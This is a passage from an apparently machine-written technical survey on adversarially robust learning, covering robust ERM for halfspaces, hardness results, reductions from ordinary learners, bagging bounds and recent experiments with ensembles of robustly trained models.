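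The lower bound does not apply to a learner that can inspect the class directly. Such a learner can find the main label of any point in this construction by checking what most predictors output there, without any calls or data. The bound is exponential in d only because d* is exponential in d in this construction. For halfspaces over 100 features, d* = d = 101, so bagging needs on the order of 100 calls.

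### When one call is easy

For halfspaces, robust ERM is often easy on robustly realizable data. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) solve it with the ellipsoid method in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*. The weights that robustly fit a training set form a convex set. The method keeps a region that contains this set, tests the weights at the region's centre, and looks for a perturbed training example that those weights mislabel. Under the pixel rule this search is immediate, since the worst perturbation shifts each feature by ρ towards the wrong label. A mislabelled perturbation shows which part of the region to cut away. The number of tests grows polynomially with the number of features and the number of bits of precision.

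The method works for any U with an efficient separation routine, which either confirms that a point is in U(x) or finds a hyperplane separating it from U(x). If U(x) is not convex, the routine has to work for its convex hull instead. This is sufficient because a halfspace that classifies all of U(x) correctly also classifies the convex hull correctly.

In 2020 this gave an efficient learner only for perturbation sets such as norm balls, where uniform convergence guarantees that a single robust ERM generalises. Bagging removes that restriction. Halfspaces have d* = d, so running the ellipsoid method on the order of d times and taking a vote learns them efficiently in the realizable setting, even if v is infinite.

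### When one call is hard

If the data are not realizable, learning halfspaces is computationally intractable in general, even without an adversary. An exception is random label noise, where each label is flipped with a fixed probability below 1/2. Montasser and colleagues gave an efficient robust learner for this case under norm-bounded perturbations.

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) relaxes the agnostic goal. The learner has to withstand only, say, 90% of the perturbation radius ρ, and its robust risk may be 10% above the best possible. The algorithm picks a random training example that its current halfspace gets wrong and passes it to an online learner, on the guess that the best halfspace gets that example right. Enough correct guesses in a row produce a good halfspace, so the algorithm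 restarts until this happens.

For inputs of length at most 1 and Euclidean perturbations, the running time grows like a polynomial times 2^(c/ρ²), for some constant c. Under the pixel rule with m features between -1 and 1, it grows like m^(c/ρ²). With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, even c = 1 would give 10^300 steps, although the number of examples needed grows only with log m. Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no proper learner can do much better under the pixel rule, assuming that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, is exponentially hard to approximate.

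An improper learner can do better on well-behaved data. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives one for inputs from a family of smooth, single-peaked distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. The learner fits a polynomial and then smooths the resulting predictor, which takes time about m^(1/ε²). This is polynomial in m for any fixed ε, but the exponent is around 100 for ε = 0.1.

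For slightly richer classes, a call can be hard even on realizable data. Predictors that output the sign of a degree-2 polynomial in m features have VC dimension of only about m²/2, and ordinary learning is efficient for them. But *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) proves that, under the pixel rule, it is NP-hard to find a predictor in this class with robust error below any given constant under 1/4. The 2026 bounds imply that order m²/ε examples are enough, but there is probably no efficient algorithm for robust ERM on them.

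Some tasks are hard for every efficient learner, whether or not it uses robust ERM. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes robust learning tasks that need few examples but are intractable for algorithms that access the data only through statistical averages. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks where ordinary learning is easy and an efficient robust predictor exists, but under a cryptographic assumption no polynomial-time learner does better than chance against the adversary. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that these tasks are artificial.

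### Building robust ERM from an ordinary learner

If U(x) contains at most k perturbations, an ordinary learner can replace robust ERM. The method in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* adds all perturbations to the training set, as the 2019 learner does, and boosts the ordinary learner on the result. After order log(nk) rounds, the vote makes no robust errors on the training data, and the method then reduces it to order d* predictors.

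A second layer of boosting, with these thinned votes as its voters, makes the result generalise. Altogether the method makes on the order of

(log n + log k)² + log(1/δ)

calls to the ordinary learner. An earlier method by Attias and colleagues needed more than k. The number of examples does not depend on k, but it is of order d d*²/ε up to logarithms. Bagging can now replace the second layer. The thinned votes belong to a class of VC dimension at most of order d d* log d*, so Montasser's theorem lowers the requirement to order d d* log d*/ε, plus the usual term for δ.

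Some dependence on k is unavoidable, because for some classes and ordinary learners, any such method needs at least log k / log(2/ε) calls unless the training set is extremely large. With k = 2^1,000 and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 131 calls. The method also has to list all nk perturbed points, which is a larger practical problem because it is impossible for images. Adversarial training avoids the list, but its search can miss the worst perturbation.

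### Experiments with votes of robust models

Two experiments from 2026 combine robustly trained models, but neither tests the learner in the theorems. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) combines adversarial training with boosting and with bagging, which trains models on different subsets of the data. The models detect intrusions into computer networks and are decision trees built with the LightGBM library, not neural networks.

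Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the combined model, compared with 25% against adversarially trained models and 56% against undefended ones. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of models rather than from voting, because the ensemble was built from the most robust type, which scored 0.95 on the paper's robustness index, compared with an average of 0.80 for adversarially trained models. The paper's title also refers to transferable attacks, which an attacker develops on one model and uses against another. The theorems assume a stronger adversary, who knows the final vote and searches for its weak points.

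*CEAR* (2026) combines five neural networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise, then applies randomised smoothing. The networks learn from the outputs of teacher networks, and each uses a different "temperature", a setting that controls how soft the teacher's labels are. On CIFAR-10, the best version had a certified accuracy of 51% at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, higher than ordinary randomised smoothing and an earlier smoothed ensemble. Certified accuracy counts only images on which the smoothed predictor is provably correct against every perturbation within that distance, so it does not depend on the strength of an attack. But the training uses random noise instead of the worst-case perturbations that robust ERM would use, and the variety among the networks comes from their temperatures.

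Hanneke and Shaeiri leave it to future work to test whether combining adversarially trained networks, as in binomial bagging, would improve robust accuracy on new data or reduce robust overfitting. Their paper and Montasser's are purely theoretical.

The guarantee may not carry over to neural networks. The realizable proofs need each predictor to be right on every perturbation of its own training examples, which adversarial training often fails to achieve. The agnostic proof allows errors, but only as few as possible. Each network would also train on only about half of the examples, which may make it less robust. For networks with millions of weights, the known bounds on d* are far larger than the number of networks anyone could train, so a vote of five or ten would have no guarantee.

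Even a small vote would take considerable compute. With a ten-step PGD attack, each training update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Training ten networks, each on a random half of the data for the usual number of passes, would therefore take about as much compute as 55 ordinary training runs. Each prediction would also take ten times as long.

A fair test would compare this vote with one large network trained using the same total compute, and with ten networks that see all the data but start from different random weights. The second comparison would show whether resampling helps, since different starting weights can already make the networks differ. The attack should target the combined output and use AutoAttack rather than PGD alone, because a network trained to resist PGD may not resist other attacks, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns.

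The comparison with a larger network matters because increasing a network's size might provide some of the same benefit as voting. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that binomial bagging could be seen as a form of overparameterisation, which means using more parameters than needed to fit the data. Other researchers have shown that, for one simple type of model with random features, an ensemble is equivalent to a single wider model. No such equivalence is known for bagged robust ERMs.
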